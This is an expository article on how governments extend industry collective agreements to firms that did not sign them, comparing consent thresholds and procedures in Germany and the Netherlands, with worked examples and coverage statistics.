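# Government extension of industry agreements to firms that did not sign: consent thresholds in labour law, farm marketing and frontier AI

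## What it means to extend an agreement, and how consent is counted

Extension is a government act that makes a private agreement binding on firms within its scope that did not agree to it. It is most familiar from labour law, where employers' associations and trade unions settle pay and conditions for an industry and a minister then applies the terms to the industry's other employers. In US farm law, a vote of growers can similarly lead to rules for the firms that pack and sell their crops. Until July 2026, the EU's AI Act let the European Commission give an AI code of practice "general validity". All three raise the question of how much of an industry must agree before the agreement may bind the rest.

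In October 2007 a labour court in Wiesbaden ordered Geotech Kancev, a company that drilled for soil samples, to pay €63,625.58 under an agreement it had never signed. Two associations of building employers and the construction workers' union had set up a welfare fund for their industry, which financed holiday pay, supplementary pensions and vocational training. The federal labour ministry had declared the agreement generally binding, so every building employer in Germany owed the fund 19.8 per cent of its gross wages, and the agreement listed drilling as building work. Geotech Kancev belonged to neither association. It complained that it had to pay as members did but had no say in the fund, and that the bill drove it into bankruptcy. In *Geotech Kancev GmbH v. Germany* (2016), the European Court of Human Rights unanimously rejected the complaint. The judges accepted that the duty to pay gave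 the company some incentive to join an association, but thought it too remote to amount to forced membership. They also noted that the company could claim money back from the fund for benefits it gave its own workers.

### Two meanings of erga omnes

Lawyers use the term *erga omnes*, Latin for "towards all", for two kinds of agreement. One covers workers who never joined the union but whose employer signed. The other also covers employers who never signed, along with their workers. Hayter and Visser (2018), in *Collective Agreements*, a volume from the International Labour Organization (ILO, the UN's labour agency), warn against confusing the two and use "extension" only for the binding of employers who did not sign. In the United States, under the National Labor Relations Act of 1935, a contract signed by a union with majority support covers every worker in the bargaining unit, union member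 or not, but labour law has no procedure for extending that contract to a competitor that did not sign. Of the 47 countries that Hayter and Visser compared for 2014 and 2015, 27 had such a procedure and used it.

### Why signatories ask for extension, and why holdouts object

A haulier that has promised its drivers higher pay must charge customers more or accept less profit. A holdout, meaning a firm within the scope of the agreement that has not agreed to it, can keep wages down, charge less and win the contract. Extension is intended to prevent this kind of underbidding, according to the order that extended the Dutch road-haulage agreement in April 2024, the Ministerie van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid's *Beroepsgoederenvervoer over de weg en de verhuur van mobiele kranen 2024/2025* (2024). The same concern appears in a 1951 ILO document, quoted by Hayter and Visser, in which employers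 outside an agreement practise, "perhaps unintentionally", a sort of "social dumping".

Firms that don't sign can also gain without undercutting anyone. If an agreement collects a levy to train apprentices, a firm that pays no levy can still hire the apprentices once others have trained them. The German building fund depended on full participation because building workers change employers often, and the fund let them carry their accrued holiday and pension rights from one firm to the next. The European Court of Human Rights reasoned that such a scheme could not give the intended security if only members of the employers' associations took part. This argument is stronger for extending a fund than for extending a wage scale, because a wage floor still protects workers in the firms it covers when other firms stay outside it, while a portable holiday account has a gap whenever the worker takes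 a job with a non-member.

The prospect of extension also makes employers more willing to sign, since a costly agreement is less risky to accept if their rivals will have to follow it. Hayter and Visser think the early laws worked this way. In Germany, which adopted extension in 1918, agreements covered fewer than 5 million workers in 1920 and 10 million in 1929, while union membership stayed around 7 million. Those figures fit the explanation, but the growth could also have come from a pact between the central union and employer federations, which had ended large employers' resistance to bargaining at about the same time as extension was adopted.

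Two Dutch hauliers outside the agreement, Getron Transport and Zijderhand Moerkapelle, filed objections to the 2024 order. Zijderhand called the agreement monopolistic and too coercive towards employers that had deliberately stayed out of the association. It also objected that this was a "standard" agreement, from which a firm may not depart even in its workers' favour. Getron argued that a single employer with more than 55 per cent of the industry's workers could in theory set everyone's terms, and compared the arrangement to a purchasing cartel. The Ministerie van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid conceded that an extension overrides individual freedom of contract while it is in force, and called this inherent in the system. It answered the cartel comparison by saying that 2,644 employers were already bound by the agreement, so Getron's theoretical case did not arise, and that EU and Dutch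 competition law exempt collective labour agreements. The number of employers answers Getron's objection for road haulage, but it would not do so in an industry where one firm employed most of the workers, because Dutch law allows a single employer to conclude a collective agreement.

Economists also object that large firms can use extension to impose costs on small firms and keep new ones out. Whether they do is an empirical question, and the evidence on wages and jobs is mixed enough to need separate discussion.

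### From private agreement to binding rule

Under most extension laws, the parties first negotiate an agreement that binds only them and their members. One or more of the parties then ask the government to extend it. The ILO's Collective Agreements Recommendation of 1951 treats such a request as the general rule, although ministers in some countries, including France, may extend an agreement without one.

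The parties asking for an extension usually supply the figures used to count consent. In the Netherlands they must state both the numbers and the method behind them. They must use the official form, Rijksoverheid's *Formulier representativiteitsgegevens* (2023), if the claimed share is below 60 per cent or someone has raised reasoned doubts about it. Firms and workers outside the agreement can object before the decision, but the Ministerie van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid treats complaints about an agreement's content or cost as normally hopeless, because the content is for the parties to decide.

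A government may require more than a sufficient share before it extends an agreement. The German statute that applied to Geotech Kancev required a committee of three employer and three employee representatives to consent, and it also required that extension appear to be in the public interest. The government judges the public interest itself, separately from the count. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (2020) held that parties to a collective agreement have no fundamental right to have it declared generally binding, and that the state cannot hand its legislative powers to private organisations at will. Finland does not add a public interest test. A board in the ministry checks whether an agreement is representative, and if it is, the agreement applies across its industry without any further decision.

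Publication turns the private agreement into law. The Dutch minister signed the haulage order on 18 April 2024, and the official gazette published it on 23 April. Once in force, such an order applies to every employer in scope, including those that enter the industry later. A firm may then seek a dispensation, which exempts it from the extended agreement. According to Hayter and Visser, a firm in the Netherlands must give compelling reasons why its markets differ from the rest of the sector's, and it must have its own valid agreement with a union. South African bargaining councils are more generous and grant over 80 per cent of applications.

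A government can revoke an extension early, as the German statute allowed, but most expire. The Dutch haulage agreement now in force expires on 31 December 2026, and the union FNV's *Voorstellenbrief cao Beroepsgoederenvervoer 2027* sets out what the union wants in the next one. Support is counted again when an extension is next requested, and the request may fail if support among employers has fallen.

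### The share and the choices behind it

Most of these laws compare a share with a representativeness threshold, the minimum portion of the industry that must stand behind an agreement before the government can extend it:

share = (units bound by consent) / (units in the reference group)

The formula leaves three things open. The first is the counting unit, which may be firms, employees, votes or volume produced. The second is the reference group, meaning the firms, workers or output that form the denominator. The third, which the law must specify, is who may vote or, more broadly, whose agreement counts as consent.

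In a hypothetical industry, ten firms employ 300, 200, 150, 100, 80, 60, 40, 30, 25 and 15 people, or 1,000 in total. The three largest sign an agreement with a union. They employ 65 per cent of the workers, which clears a 60 per cent threshold counted by employees. But they are only 30 per cent of the firms, so the agreement fails even a 50 per cent threshold counted by firms. A rival agreement signed by the seven smaller firms would have the opposite results, with 70 per cent of the firms but only 35 per cent of the employees. Switzerland normally requires a majority on both counts. Under that rule the three largest firms would need three more to sign, and the three smallest would be enough, although they employ only 70 people between them. A double test therefore gives small firms more bargaining power than a count of employees alone.

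Dutch road haulage is close to the invented case. According to the Ministerie van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid, the agreement directly bound 2,644 of the industry's 7,132 employers, about 37 per cent, and they employed 67.72 per cent of its workers. On those figures, the average bound employer had roughly three and a half times as many workers as the average holdout. The agreement passed comfortably because Dutch law counts workers rather than employers.

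The reference group can matter just as much. Suppose an eleventh firm with 150 employees turns out to belong to the invented industry. The signatories' share drops to 650 out of 1,150, about 57 per cent, and the agreement no longer reaches 60 per cent. Deliveroo, a meal-delivery company that belonged to no employers' association, made a similar argument. The Dutch courts held that carrying meals by bicycle is paid transport of goods by road, so the extended haulage agreement covered the company. De Brauw, the law firm that represented the union in that case, recounts in *Deliveroo to apply mandatory collective bargaining agreement and pay pension contributions* (2023) that Deliveroo replied that there would have been no majority if it had been counted. The Hoge Raad (2023), the Dutch Supreme Court, dismissed the company's appeal over the haulage agreement without giving reasons. According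 to De Brauw, the court held in a parallel case about the industry's compulsory pension fund that a ministerial decree stays valid even if it later emerges that the required majority would not have been met with an overlooked employer included.

There is a good practical reason for that rule, since without it every newly discovered firm could unsettle the obligations of thousands of others. But it weakens a useful restraint on how broadly an agreement applies. The parties to a Dutch agreement write its scope clause themselves. A broad clause binds more firms but also enlarges the denominator, which makes the threshold harder to reach. When a firm can be inside the scope but outside the count, the parties can bind it without raising the number they need to reach the threshold.

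Under Dutch labour law, nobody votes on extension. An employer consents by belonging to an association that signed, and all its employees then count towards the numerator, whether or not they belong to a union. The 67.72 per cent in road haulage is therefore the share of workers whose employers had consented, not the share of drivers who approved of the deal. (Getron pointed out that the unions had called it a bad agreement in the national press. The ministry answered that the request had been made on their behalf too.) Swiss law also requires that half of the employees belong to unions, but the authorities do not apply this test. Where a law does provide for ballots, abstention affects the result. If the ten invented firms voted with one vote per employee, and only the three largest and the three smallest took part, the signatories would have 650 of 720 votes, or 90 per cent, without having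 persuaded anyone new.

Some legislatures set no fixed number and instead require that an agreement be "important" or "significant", leaving a minister to judge whether it is. Such wording makes extension possible in industries of scattered small firms, where no association could organise a majority, but a holdout cannot work out in advance whether it will be bound. Kerckhofs, Welz and colleagues (2016), in *The concept of representativeness at national, international and European level*, report that the ILO's supervisory experts want criteria of representativeness to be objective, precise and predetermined, a standard that a percentage meets more easily than a word like "significant".

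The labour-law entries below follow Hayter and Visser. The percentages measure different things, so a higher one is not necessarily harder to meet.

| System | Whose consent counts | Counting unit | What extension requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, before 2015 | Employers bound by the agreement | Employees | At least 50% |
| Germany, since 2015 | Parties to the agreement | No fixed unit | "Overriding importance" |
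| Netherlands | Members of the employers' associations | Employees | 60%; 55% or less in special cases |
| France | Trade unions | Employees represented | More than 30% on the union side |
| US farm marketing orders | Producers | Votes | Approval in a producer vote, as a rule |

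## Germany: from a 50 percent rule to a public interest test with an employer veto

Until August 2014, the German government could extend a collective agreement only if the employers already bound by it employed at least half of the workers within its scope. Parliament then replaced that threshold with a broader public interest test. It kept the separate requirement that a committee of employer and union representatives consent. Much of the current argument about extension in Germany concerns that committee.

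### The procedure in section 5

Under section 5 of the Collective Agreements Act (Tarifvertragsgesetz), which the legal publisher Haufe reproduces, the union and the employers' association that made an agreement must apply jointly to the federal labour ministry to have it extended. Before 2014 either could apply alone. The reform that dropped the 50 percent rule therefore also let either party block an extension by not joining the application.

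The ministry must then let employers and workers whom the extension would newly bind comment in writing and speak at a public hearing. It must give the same opportunity to interested unions and employers' associations, and to the labour authorities of the Länder (the German states) where the agreement applies. Firms that did not sign can object at this stage, but they have no vote.

The ministry can extend an agreement only if the bargaining committee (Tarifausschuss) votes in favour. The Confederation of German Employers' Associations (BDA) and the German Trade Union Confederation (DGB) each propose three members, whom the ministry appoints for four years. The ministry must also find that extension appears necessary in the public interest, so it may refuse even when the committee consents. If the labour authority of an affected Land objects, the ministry also needs the federal government's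 approval.

The ministry can, and usually does, hand a case to a Land, which has a committee of the same kind. Between 2019 and 2025, 134 of the 199 applications under section 5 went to the Länder, according to the government's answer to a parliamentary question (Deutscher Bundestag, *Entwicklung der Allgemeinverbindlicherklärung von Tarifverträgen in Deutschland*, 2026).

The last step is publication in the Bundesanzeiger, the federal gazette. A recent notice extends the construction fund's agreement from 1 July 2025, names the union and the two employers' associations that signed it, and lists restrictions on whom it binds. Since 2014 such notices have had to include the agreement's rules. Before then, a firm could owe money under rules that the gazette had never printed, and had to ask one of the bargaining parties for a copy and pay for it.

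The ministry also needs the committee's consent to revoke an extension early, and some extensions last a long time. The current register, the Bundesministerium für Arbeit und Soziales' *Verzeichnis der für allgemeinverbindlich erklärten Tarifverträge* (2026), still lists an agreement on working times for orthopaedic jobs in Bavarian shoemaking that was extended in October 1952.

### From half the workers to "overriding importance"

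The ministry could waive the old 50 per cent test only to relieve a social emergency. Employers are normally bound by an agreement through membership of the association that signed it, so the share of employees working for bound employers fell as firms left the associations or never joined. From the mid-1990s many associations also offered a membership "without agreement" (*ohne Tarif*, or OT), which gives a firm the association's services without binding it to the collective agreements. An OT member's employees were included in the total used for the test but did not count towards the 50 per cent. More and more agreements failed the requirements, which the Japanese labour research institute JILPT gives as the reason for the reform.

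The Act of 11 August 2014 removed the 50 percent rule (Hayter and Visser date the change to 2015). Extension now appears necessary in the public interest, as a rule, if the agreement has gained "overriding importance" for working conditions in its scope, or if extension is needed to protect the effectiveness of collective bargaining against the consequences of undesirable economic developments. The words "as a rule" allow the ministry to refuse extension even when one of these conditions is met, or to find a public interest on other grounds.

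Under the government's explanation of the bill, the ministry may judge an agreement's importance by counting the employees of bound employers, those whose individual contracts refer to the agreement, and those whose employers otherwise follow its terms. Suppose association members employ 40 per cent of an industry's workers, and non-members that copy the agreement into their contracts employ another 25 per cent. Under the old rule only the 40 per cent counted, so the application failed. Under the new test the agreement shapes the conditions of 65 per cent, which makes a good case for overriding importance. The German word, *überwiegend*, also means "predominant", so the idea of a majority remains. But the ministry can now reach a majority by counting employees of firms that follow the terms voluntarily and never agreed to be bound by them, which is weaker consent than membership.

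The new law has a separate provision for agreements that set up a joint fund, such as the one in construction. The ministry may extend these agreements to keep the fund working if they finance certain benefits, including holiday pay and training. An employer must then pay into the fund even if a different collective agreement already binds it. According to figures from the Bundesministerium für Arbeit und Soziales, 79 of the 321 extensions granted on applications from 2014 to 2025 rested wholly or partly on this provision. The Bundesregierung's *Nationaler Aktionsplan zur Förderung von Tarifverhandlungen in Deutschland* (2026), the federal government's plan for promoting collective bargaining, credits the reform above all with stabilising such funds.

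### The construction fund and the missing proof

The 50 percent rule caused the most trouble after Parliament had abolished it. The dispute was partly about the legal nature of an extension, a question the Federal Constitutional Court had answered in 1977. An agreement binds an association's members because they joined, which cannot justify binding outsiders. The court therefore described extension, in its effect on outsiders, as a law-making act of its own kind, between self-regulation by the bargaining parties and legislation by the state. It rests on the constitutional freedom to form associations and bargain collectively. The court considered this compatible with democracy because the state decides for itself whether the public interest requires the extension.

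The welfare fund SOKA-BAU had billed the drilling company Geotech Kancev. Other building firms that did not want to pay the fund asked the courts to examine whether the extensions behind its bills were valid. On 21 September 2016 the Federal Labour Court held that the extensions of 2008, 2010 and 2014 were invalid.

One defect was that civil servants had handled some extensions as routine business. The Bundesministerium für Arbeit und Soziales notes in its register that the extensions of the agreements from 2007 and 2009 failed because the ministry's leadership had not dealt with them. Because an extension makes law for people who never consented to it, someone who answers to Parliament has to take responsibility for it, in this case the minister or a state secretary.

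The court also found no adequate basis for the assumption that employers bound by the agreement employed half of the workers. When the ministry extended the fund's agreement, it exempted certain firms, mainly members of other industries' associations, and left their employees out of the total. The court held that those employees had to be included because the statute referred to the scope of the agreement itself, not to the narrower scope of the extension. An association can count its members' employees fairly easily, but nobody had a reliable total for all the workers within the agreement's scope, because official statistics do not follow the boundaries that bargaining parties draw around an industry.

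The rulings put years of contributions in doubt. SOKA-BAU faced claims for repayment and could no longer rely on the extensions to collect what firms still owed. In May 2017 Parliament responded with a statute, SokaSiG, that applied the fund's agreements by law to every employer in their scope, going back to 2006. This required no application, no consent from the committee and no proof of what share of workers were employed by firms already bound by the agreements. A second statute, SokaSiG2, did the same later that year for agreements in other industries.

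Firms that had not signed challenged both statutes. In the Bundesarbeitsgericht (Federal Labour Court) case *10 AZR 573/18* (2020), which concerned the second statute, the employer argued that Parliament had imposed debts retroactively and infringed the freedom to stay out of an association. It also argued that a legislature cannot simply decree that the conditions for an extension had been met, and that validating an invalid extension after the fact breaches the separation of powers. In August 2020 the Constitutional Court declined to take up complaints against the first statute, reasoning that employers had no legitimate expectation of escaping the contributions because the extensions had appeared valid and firms should have expected to pay.

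That answer is persuasive for firms that had paid for years without complaint, but less so for firms that had contested the extensions from the start and turned out to be right. In January 2020 the Constitutional Court had also rejected complaints against the 2016 rulings, a setback for the fund's side.

Parliament could repair the defect, but the administration could not. In February 2022, according to the Bundesministerium für Arbeit und Soziales, the Federal Labour Court also struck down an attempt to retroactively restore the extension of a 2009 pay agreement for security guards in Hesse. In the register, an asterisk marks the older extensions that, according to the files, no minister or state secretary had dealt with. These extensions stay on the register until the underlying agreement ends.

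The new test has produced less litigation at federal level. Between 2019 and April 2026 the ministry took part in one court case about the validity of an extension, again in construction, and the applicant withdrew it. The vaguer standard may explain this as much as better administration does, because a firm that objects to an extension no longer has a figure to disprove.

### How a tied vote becomes a veto

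The bargaining committee has three union members and three employer members, so neither side has a majority. If the union members all support an application and the employer members all oppose it, the vote is tied, the committee has not consented, and the ministry cannot extend the agreement. Union members could block an application in the same way but almost never want to, as Günther and Höpner (2022) point out in *Why does Germany abstain from statutory bargaining extensions*.

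The employers who vote need not come from the industry concerned. On 1 April 2026, the three full members on the employers' side of the federal committee represented the metal and electrical industry, the chemical industry and the skilled trades. Associations from construction, retail and hospitality supplied only deputies. Even when construction employers and their union apply jointly for an extension, they therefore depend on the votes of representatives from the metal and chemical industries.

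Günther and Höpner think this explains much of the decline in extensions. They count about 200 cases over two decades in which an industry's own union and employers wanted an extension, but either the committee vetoed it or they withdrew the application because they expected it to fail. In their account, the veto serves exporters in particular. A car manufacturer, for example, pays less for security and cleaning services if its suppliers can undercut the collective agreement. The voting rule is clear, but the evidence about motives is thinner, since it comes from the timing of the decline and from interviews in 2016 and 2017 with 15 German respondents from associations, unions and the labour ministry.

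Open refusals have since become rare. Of the 199 applications from 2019 to 2025, the authorities granted 184 and refused nine, the parties withdrew five, and one was still pending in April 2026. All nine refusals came from the Länder. Saxony refused to extend the security industry's agreement three times, while other Länder kept extending their own security agreements. The Länder do not have to give reasons, so the published notices do not show whether the committee or the labour authority was responsible. The ministry's register lists only 27 refusals and withdrawals between 2014 and 2021, which suggests most of the 200 failures Günther and Höpner describe happened before the reform.

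The veto may still have force even if few applications are refused, because parties that expect a tied committee vote have little reason to apply. They may also ask for less. Of 98 pay agreements extended since 2019, 45 became binding only for some of their pay grades, but the government's answer in the Bundestag does not separate restrictions the parties requested from those the committee insisted on.

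In 2021 the city-state of Bremen proposed changing the voting rule (Freie Hansestadt Bremen, 2021). Under its draft, the committee could have rejected a joint application only by a majority vote, so a tie would not have blocked it. Either party could again have applied alone, and a chair with a vote would have broken ties on those applications. The draft also required published reasons for a refusal and defined both standard cases of public interest more precisely. The statute in force still requires the committee's consent.

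### The ordinance route

Some industries can avoid the veto by using the Posted Workers Act (Arbeitnehmer-Entsendegesetz). The Act was designed for firms abroad that send workers to German sites, but it also covers workers regularly employed in Germany. One of its purposes is to secure fair competition by extending the reach of industry agreements (LawEuro, *Act on Mandatory Working Conditions for Workers Posted Across Borders*, 2021, English translation). The labour ministry extends an agreement by ordinance, a form of secondary legislation, which the employer members of the bargaining committee cannot block with a tied vote.

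The route is narrower than section 5. It requires a nationwide agreement, which excludes the regional pay scales that make up a large part of the extensions under section 5. Only the federal ministry can use it, and in practice it mostly produces minimum wages for particular industries. Until 2014 the Act listed the industries that could apply, and that year's reform opened it to all. The ministry granted all 27 applications made between 2019 and 2025, in trades such as roofing, scaffolding, building cleaning and airport security.

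### Why German and Dutch employers disagree

The Netherlands has a similar extension law and uses it far more. In 2017 the Dutch government had extended 47 per cent of agreements and the German authorities 1.6 per cent. Paster, Oude Nijhuis and Kiecker (2020) tried to explain this gap in *To Extend or Not to Extend*. They chose the two countries for their similarities, including export-oriented economies and union membership of about 17 per cent. They interviewed nine representatives of employers' associations in each country and examined government data and the associations' policy statements.

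They answer that German associations tend to see competition from cheaper firms outside the agreement as a useful check on what unions can demand, while Dutch associations see it as a danger to industry-wide bargaining. German employers, they add, are also more suspicious of the state compelling firms in labour relations. The BDA takes this view in *The declaration of general applicability of collective agreements is an exceptional instrument*, arguing that freedom of association includes the right to stay out of a bargaining party, so extension should remain an exception.

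The largest Dutch employers' federation opposed the extension law of 1937, calling it an "unprecedented restraint" on business. After the war, the employers' federations came to value the law for the stability it brought. According to Paster and colleagues, extension directly brings only about 7 per cent more Dutch workers under agreements, but it also removes a reason for firms to leave their association, since they would have to follow the agreement anyway.

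Günther and Höpner accept that employers are responsible for the difference, and that the two countries' employers see wage competition differently. They doubt that German employers object to state compulsion on principle. In 2003 the BDA asked the government for a law allowing individual companies to depart from industry agreements, which suggests that it objects to state action mainly when the action is unhelpful to employers. Employers in construction, the skilled trades, textiles and security services also relied on extension for decades, because new firms could enter those markets easily and labour made up much of the cost. After reunification, employers and unions used extension to apply western German terms in the east, where the number of extensions rose from 7 in 1991 to 179 in 1999.

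On their account, the change came with the spread of OT membership, which began in the metal industry after a severe recession and a bitter pay dispute. An association that lets members opt out of its agreement can hardly ask the government to impose it on everybody. Where OT membership remained rare, as in construction, the associations still wanted extensions, and the veto of other industries became the obstacle.

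Two countries are too few to settle the matter, because the Netherlands differs from Germany both in its employers' opinions and in having no committee in which other industries vote. Changes within Germany provide some further evidence. The committee already existed in the decades when employers in construction or retail could extend their agreements if they wished, so the voting rule alone cannot explain the decline. What employers wanted must also have changed. But once the national federation had turned against extension, the rule let it override industries that still favoured it. The two explanations lead to different practical advice. Paster and colleagues recommend talks between the national federations, while Günther and Höpner want to reform the committee.

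### Current use and the law of 2026

On 1 January 2026, 225 agreements extended under section 5 were in force, not counting ordinances. Germany had 32,096 valid industry-level agreements in 2025, so about 0.7 per cent were extended. Earlier percentages, such as the 5.4 per cent that Günther and Höpner give for the early 1990s, are not strictly comparable, because the government has counted extensions consistently on a fixed date only since 2022. By that count, the number rose only slightly in four years, from 211 to 225.

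Meanwhile the share of employees who work for an employer bound by a collective agreement fell from 79 per cent in 1996 to 49 per cent in 2024. It was still 49 per cent in 2025, according to Federal Statistical Office figures reported by the employer-funded campaign INSM in *Tarifbindung 2025 unverändert bei 49 Prozent*. More extensions of the usual kind would do little to raise this rate, since it counts employees whose employer is party to an agreement or belongs to an association that is. The federal government would count employees of outside firms only if the state had extended essentially all of an industry's agreements to those firms, and no industry currently meets that condition.

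EU law requires member states with collective bargaining coverage below 80 per cent to draw up an action plan. During the consultation for Germany's plan, the union confederation DGB asked for easier extension and for limits on OT membership, which lets firms belong to an employers' association without being bound by its agreements. Most employers' associations opposed both, but the electrical trades' association supported limits on OT membership, and the hairdressers offered their industry as a pilot for changes to the extension rules. A meeting between the DGB and the employers' confederation BDA in November 2025 ended without agreement.

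Parliament instead passed a procurement law, the *Tariftreuegesetz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026), which has been in force since 1 May 2026. It requires firms that carry out federal contracts to give their workers the conditions of the relevant collective agreement. The labour ministry sets these conditions in an ordinance for each industry, which either a union or an employers' association can request alone. A holdout can still avoid the agreement by forgoing federal contracts, whereas an extension under section 5 would bind it regardless. The BDA nevertheless objects to the government's general direction. Its *Tarifhalbjahr 2026* (2026) calls for limits on state steering of collective bargaining and predicts that the action plan will not strengthen coverage.

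## The Netherlands: a graded majority of employees, with exemptions

In the Netherlands the labour minister decides on extensions, based mainly on a count of workers, and employers in other industries have no veto. Critics of the system point out that only about 15 per cent of employees belong to a union, yet a union's signature can help set the terms for an entire industry.

### An "important majority"

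The power to extend comes from a 1937 act. Political debate about Dutch collective agreements nearly always turns to it, according to *Wet op het algemeen verbindend verklaren van cao's* (2019), an account of the law by the employers' association AWVN. The act allows the extension of provisions that already apply to an "important majority" of the people working in the industry, but it gives no percentage. An amendment to the bill, in the Staten-Generaal's *Gewijzigd ontwerp van wet*, added that the minister had to judge the majority important.

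Opponents of the bill argued that an employer could have honourable reasons for staying out of an agreement, such as wanting to vary wages more than it allowed. The Staten-Generaal's *Algemeen verbindend en onverbindend verklaren van bepalingen van collectieve arbeidsovereenkomsten* records this objection. It also contains a reply to the fear that the government would go on to extend price agreements: prices were a different matter, and a separate law already dealt with them.

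The percentages come from a policy rule, the Toetsingskader AVV (assessment framework), which the minister can amend without a new act. The Staatscourant's *Wijziging Toetsingskader Algemeenverbindendverklaring cao-bepalingen (AVV)* (2019), a notice in the official gazette, sets them out. A majority of 60 per cent or more always counts as important. A majority of between 55 and 60 per cent also counts, unless the agreement has little support within its scope or the majority is very unevenly distributed. Below 55 per cent, the minister refuses to extend the agreement except in special circumstances.

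The framework gives examples of what could count against an agreement in the middle band. Objections may indicate weak support, as may a union's refusal to sign an agreement it helped negotiate. Support may also be uneven between large and small firms, or between branches of the industry. At 60 per cent the minister no longer has to consider these factors. Support for the road-haulage agreement came disproportionately from larger firms, but it exceeded 60 per cent, so the check for uneven support did not apply.

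### Counting the workers

The framework gives the example of a hypothetical industry with 2,000 employers and 15,000 workers. The associations that signed the agreement have 1,000 members, which employ 10,000 of the workers. That is two thirds, so the agreement qualifies.

The Dutch Supreme Court ruled in June 1983 that non-union workers also count toward the majority. This makes some sense, because a separate act of 1927 normally requires an employer that is party to an agreement to give its non-union workers the same terms. The 1937 act uses the word "persons" rather than "employees", so the count can also include contractors, according to a Rijksoverheid document on the travel industry.

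Both figures in the fraction depend on the agreement's scope clause. The first row below is the framework's example, and the others are invented variations on it.

| Scope of the agreement | Workers of bound employers | All workers in scope | Share | Result |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Original industry | 10,000 | 15,000 | 66.7% | Qualifies |
| Adds a trade of 3,000 workers, with no association members | 10,000 | 18,000 | 55.6% | Qualifies unless support is weak or very uneven |
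| Adds a trade of 4,000 workers, with no association members | 10,000 | 19,000 | 52.6% | Refused unless circumstances are special |
| Leaves out a branch of 3,000 workers, 500 of them employed by members | 9,500 | 12,000 | 79.2% | Qualifies |

In the second row, the agreement has enough workers behind it overall, but nobody in the added trade has consented, which gives the minister a reason to refuse under the check for uneven support. If the original industry had been better organised, the parties could have added the same trade and stayed above 60 per cent, and the check would not have helped that trade's firms.

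The minister will not extend an agreement if its scope clause is unclear or overlaps with that of another extended agreement. An overlap would put a worker's contract under two sets of compulsory terms. The parties are supposed to settle an overlap themselves, but if they fail, the minister can leave the disputed area out of the extension. If the whole scope overlaps, the minister rejects the newer request. Once the earlier extension expires, neither agreement can be extended until the parties resolve the overlap.

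In principle, applicants' figures may be no more than a year old on the date the agreement starts. The ministry can check samples. Dutch industry codes, like the German statistics, seldom match an agreement's scope exactly, and the parties then have to do further research. For the travel industry, the research firm Panteia (2025) prepared a return that used the agreement's own scope for both numbers.

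Turnover also complicates the count. In hospitality and temporary agency work, the parties had reported how many workers passed through the industry instead of how many were working on a given date, and the ministry had to correct their figures before it could add up national totals. Parties applying to prolong an existing extension don't have to submit new figures, so an agreement can remain extended after it has lost the majority that first qualified it.

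### Objections and dispensation

Outsiders can object while a request for extension is open for inspection. An earlier version of the framework, in the Staatscourant (1998), also treated a firm's request for exemption as an objection. Complaints about cost seldom succeed, but a dispute over scope or dispensation can suspend the procedure. The Ministerie van SZW's *Brief van de minister van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid* (2025), a letter from the labour minister to Parliament, describes industries in which the same complicated objections return with every request. If the previous extension runs out before the minister decides, holdouts are free of the agreement until the decision, so even an objection that fails can gain them some time.

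The minister found no clear rise in the average length of the process over five years, and found that the longest delays most often came from an interruption on the side of the parties requesting the extension.

A dispensation is harder to obtain. The firm must have its own collective agreement and weighty reasons, chiefly that its business differs on essential points from the others in scope, and it must show that an exemption fits the purpose of the 1937 act. In 1997 a pencil factory, Bruynzeel, objected to the extended agreement for the wood-processing industry. The minister rejected the objection because the firm had no company agreement, according to the Staatscourant (1997). A firm that does not want to bargain with a union therefore cannot get a dispensation.

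From 2021 to 2025 the minister granted eight dispensations and refused 13 requests, six of them on formal grounds such as lateness. These figures come from the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), the minister's replies to questions from the lower house. They exclude exemptions granted by the parties to an industry's agreement, which the ministry does not count. Most agreements allow these exemptions, and the ministry wants firms to seek one before applying to the minister. A firm that did not sign must then ask an association of its competitors, and the union that negotiated the terms, to exempt it.

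The minister conceded in the same replies that the criteria for dispensation are too open and invite long arguments. According to the coalition agreement, dispensation fits poorly with new, innovative industries. The government plans to clarify the criteria and simplify the procedure, and is considering a national committee for disputes over scope. In May 2026 it was still working on these changes with employers and unions, and the minister promised Parliament a timetable shortly after the summer.

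### Excluded clauses and time limits

The minister extends individual provisions of an agreement, but cannot extend some of them, such as clauses that treat members of the signing organisations better than outsiders. If firms that did not sign must pay into a training fund, for example, the fund has to be open to them and their workers on the same conditions. Pensions are not covered by this framework because a separate law makes membership of an industry's pension fund compulsory.

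Other exclusions prevent the parties from binding outsiders to more than the minister has approved. The framework rules out clauses that require every individual employment contract to incorporate the agreement's full text, because they would bind holdouts to the provisions that the minister had left out. It also bars references to a website for binding rules that do not appear in the agreement, although the parties may refer to one for practical information.

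An industry fund must also publish audited accounts of its spending, and the minister can withdraw the extension of the fund's provisions if it does not. But the ministry does not judge whether the spending is lawful or effective.

The framework makes no distinction between minimum terms and standard terms, so the haulier Zijderhand's objection to a "standard" agreement had little chance.

Under the 1937 act, an extension can last at most two years, or five for provisions about funds, and cannot apply retroactively. Industry agreements run for 20 months on average, so an extension often ends sooner because the agreement itself expires. During any gap between extensions, the agreement does not bind non-member firms, but members remain bound through their association. Funds must keep separate accounts for the two groups so they can collect the right contributions during a gap.

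### How many workers extension adds

In January 2025, 175 industry agreements were in force or had recently expired, and 95 of them counted as extended. The Ministerie van SZW's *Cao's in Nederland 2025* (2025) puts the number of workers under industry agreements at 5.68 million. Signatory employers employed 4.76 million of them, and extension added 915,300, or 16 per cent of the total, down from 18 per cent in 2023 and 17 per cent in 2024. These figures slightly overstate the effect of extension, because the ministry assumes that it will extend a new agreement if it extended the previous one. It made an exception for one large agreement for temporary agency workers, whose expected extension had not come through, so the 2025 total leaves out the agency workers whom extension would have added.

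The 95 extended agreements covered 3.68 million workers, about a quarter of whom were added by extension. On average, signatory employers therefore employed about three quarters of the workers in scope, well above the 60 per cent threshold. Hospitality was closer to the threshold, with extension adding roughly a third of the covered workers.

About 72.5 per cent of Dutch employees had a collective agreement in 2024. If the 915,300 workers lost theirs and nothing else changed, coverage would drop to about 62 per cent. This drop is larger than the 7 per cent direct effect that Paster and colleagues reported, though the two figures may not measure the same thing. Neither includes the indirect effect of extension on firms' membership of their associations.

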